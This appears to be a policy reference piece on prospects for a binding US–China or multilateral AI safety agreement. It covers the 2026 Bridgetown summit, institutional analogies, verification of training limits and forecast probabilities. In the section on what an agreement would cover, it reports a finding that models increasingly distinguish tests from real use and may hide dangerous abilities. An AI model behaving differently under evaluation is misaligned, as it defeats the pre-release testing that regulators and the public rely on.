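UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for something faster and weaker than a treaty. At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, which he hosted with Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, he called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed contents as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

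Three days before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something governments could use to build their own safety systems. Independent oversight of a voluntary framework can reach only the companies and governments that accept it, so the proposal fails the second condition by design, which may also make it achievable. A year from Bridgetown would be November 2027, two months after governments review the Global Digital Compact.

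The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. The summit called for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that governments could share. Gill had a good argument for this emphasis. He said rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A treaty duty to report or contain AI incidents would have little effect in a country with nobody to detect them.

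Mottley wanted something more forceful, and it would not require a treaty. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said that power had to be a condition of sale. President Macron argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. Barbados has too small a market to impose such terms alone, but a large group of buyers could.

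The next day Guterres went further, asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called for negotiations on a legally binding text only for autonomous weapons.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and no successor has been chosen. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that ten secret straw polls in the Security Council had failed to produce a winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with support from 11 of 15 members, but two of her four opponents were permanent members with a veto. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight supporters and only one opponent among the permanent members. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and knows the most about international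 inspections, had three supporters. Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter does not cover a failure to agree. Some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker.

Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) called the choice of the next Secretary-General critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, because Guterres had sponsored much of the UN's work on AI. A Secretary-General can convene summits, commission reports and embarrass governments, but cannot vote or start a treaty negotiation. The vacancy threatens the one-year framework, which depends on somebody pushing it, but matters much less to a binding agreement, which depends on the United States and China.

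### How far does the IAEA analogy hold?

People who want an international AI agency usually have the IAEA in mind. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. It gained its broadest inspection task only after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to let it inspect their nuclear material. An AI agency could similarly begin with test methods and training, and receive inspection powers later.

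The IAEA analogy is weakest on whom to inspect. The IAEA mostly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, since few others have anything comparable to inspect.

Uranium and plutonium are also easier to track than software. Inspectors can weigh them, seal their containers and put cameras in storage rooms, while a developer can copy a finished model onto a few disks. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the stock of advanced chips needed for training. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a violator could finish one in about eleven months with 35,000 chips, the number Washington approved for G42 in 2025. Those chips would draw about 100 megawatts, as much as the homes in a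 small city.

Inspectors could probably find a single secret site of that size, but ten sites of 3,500 chips each would be much harder to find because they would look like ordinary commercial data centres. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from answering users without seeing trade secrets. More efficient training would weaken the limit too, because a developer who doubles efficiency needs only half the chips to reach the same ability. An agency would therefore need the power to lower the threshold without a new treaty, and governments rarely give international officials such power.

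Other models may fit better for some purposes. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, drew on disease control. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. The rules bind every member that has not opted out. But the WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its consent, which seriously limited it in China in early 2020.

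Guterres cited aviation as an industry that earned trust because governments held its makers to account. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own aircraft and other countries recognise the certificate if it meets agreed minimum standards. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators instead of inspecting every plane. An AI body could work the same way and would need far fewer inspectors than one that examined every model. However, each leading country would need a regulator for it to audit, and the United States has no agency that certifies frontier models.

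### What the agreement would cover

The best venue depends on the duty, because some duties are much easier to check and to put into law than others.

| Duty | How others could check | Main difficulty | Most suitable venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Compare the warning with damage seen at home | Governments may learn late or stay silent | US–China deal, then a treaty open to all |
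| Testing before release | Repeat the tests, or audit the regulator that supervised them | Models can behave differently under test | National regulators with shared methods, backed by buyers |
| Limits on training | Count chips, measure power use and inspect data centres | Hidden sites and commercial secrecy | US–China deal joined by countries that host large data centres |

Countries could agree quickly to notify each other of AI incidents. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told other countries little until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments at the IAEA had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed. The IAEA worked as a venue for all three because the convention did not limit anyone's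 reactors.

A duty to notify other countries of AI incidents is also the easiest one for an American president to accept legally. The 1971 nuclear accident agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on crisis management and on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

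The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. No choice of venue solves this problem, and a treaty that fixed one set of tests could soon certify unsafe models. National regulators can replace a bad test in weeks, and an agreement among them on methods would be easier to update than a treaty. The EU can already demand tests, and other buyers could ask for the same results.

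The report is a modest example of international cooperation. China nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel, but the United States is not on the published list of nominating governments.

Limits on training would be the most demanding kind of agreement for any venue. Both leading countries would have to admit inspectors or accept devices that report on their chips, and the Gulf states and other countries that host data centers would have to join. The United States would probably need new legislation or the Senate's consent to a treaty. The General Assembly could still provide useful parts of the arrangement, such as a fund for countries that gave up the chance to build large models.

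### The case against a binding agreement

Sceptics can point out that the United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting weapons. They did conclude a formal agreement in 1998 to hold talks on safety at sea, but their two 2014 memoranda, on notice of major military activities and on encounters between ships and aircraft, are not binding. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Other commitments have weakened too, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

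Some opponents think an agreement would be harmful even if the two governments wanted it. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he thinks it would help China catch up. The Biological Weapons Convention gives this fear some basis, since one party obeyed the treaty while another secretly kept developing weapons. Countries behind the frontier worry instead that an agreement would create a closed club, as India thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. An agreement written in 2027 may also rely on a measure, such as computing power, that turns out to be the wrong one by 2030.

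These objections are strong against training limits, which nobody can yet verify well, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents. A government would gain little by hiding an accident, and the other side might discover it anyway. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes but not trust. The 1963 test ban supports part of that argument, because the rival powers that signed it distrusted each other and banned only tests that each could detect for itself.

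A binding reporting duty would have two advantages over a promise. Private companies hold most of the information, and while an American president can ask them to report an accident, a treaty backed by legislation could require them to. A binding text would also force the two governments to agree on the same wording, which they failed to do after Shenzhen. The agreement still might not last, since the United States has left several arms treaties by giving the required notice.

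The fear of a closed club is harder to answer, because even under a rule that treated every country alike, the first models to pass the tests would be American and Chinese. Other governments would therefore have to bargain for access before they joined.

### How likely is it, and where?

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgement as of early December 2026. They concern an agreement that is binding under international law, is in force for both the United States and China, and contains at least one specific duty about frontier AI, such as reporting serious incidents. Joint statements and voluntary declarations do not count.

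| Step | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept a single written text with specific duties on AI | 35% | 55% |
| They make that text legally binding | 30% | 42% |
| It takes effect for both in time | 90% | 90% |
| All three steps | About 10% | About 20% |

The odds of a shared text are fairly high because the two governments have already announced a warning channel and need to settle how it works. The odds of a binding text are lower, given the 2014 memoranda. The odds in the later column are higher mainly because the longer period leaves more time for a serious accident and includes the first two years of a new American president's term.

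Of the 20% for 2030, about 11 points are for an agreement that requires only incident notice, 5 for one that also requires testing, and 4 for one that limits training.

Public forecasts are older and disagree. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave 19% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. An earlier forecast on a similar question, whether both would sign such a treaty before 2030, had reached 35% with only 19 forecasters (Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). Both questions concern treaties that control or monitor AI development, so an agreement only to report accidents might not count. The comparable figure in this report is therefore about 9%, half the lower public forecast. Since those forecasts, the US has rejected global governance outright and ruled out mandatory licensing at home, but its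 talks with China have also restarted.

Forecasters were more pessimistic about a multilateral treaty banning autonomous weapons. In October 2025 they gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign one before 2031, according to Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021).

If a binding agreement with both leaders does exist by the end of 2030, the most likely places where negotiators will have written it are these:

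| Venue | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US–China deal, whether or not others join | 72% | The only venue with no failed condition |
| Security Council | 8% | Could act within weeks of a disaster |
| UN-mandated negotiation | 7% | A new American government might join one, or a short notice treaty might go quickly |
| New agency | 4% | Would need a founding treaty that both leaders accept |
| G20 | 3% | Might launch talks among its members |
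| Allied club | 2% | China would have to join an existing group's text |
| Geneva summit | 2% | Might turn a voluntary text into a negotiation |
| Council of Europe protocol | 1% | Would need both leaders to ratify in a European body |
| WAICO | 1% | Would need the United States to join, or to sign a text written there |

There is perhaps a 10% chance that at least 20 states will bring a treaty on frontier AI into force by the end of 2030 without the two leaders, America and China. Such a treaty could set conditions on the models its members buy, but it would not regulate training in either leading country.

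Some events would change the 20% estimate for 2030 considerably.

| Event | New estimate |
|---|---|
| The two governments sign a single text on the warning channel during 2027 | 28% |
| Both let outside inspectors test a way of monitoring data centres | 35% |
| An AI system causes mass deaths or a long national outage, and both governments accept the cause | 40% |
| One government conceals an incident and the other finds out | 12% |
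| A dispute over chips ends the dialogue | 10% |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States kept chip controls out of September's talks. Excluding them lowers the risk of the last event but does not remove it. An accident would not necessarily help either. Chernobyl produced a treaty within months because everyone could identify the reactor, whereas an AI attack through several countries' networks could leave each government blaming the other.

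The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal by scientists and public figures, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Governments will miss that date. The next scheduled negotiation is the Global Dialogue in May 2027, but even a good text there would change the estimate by at most a point or two, because its "common understandings" will not be binding.
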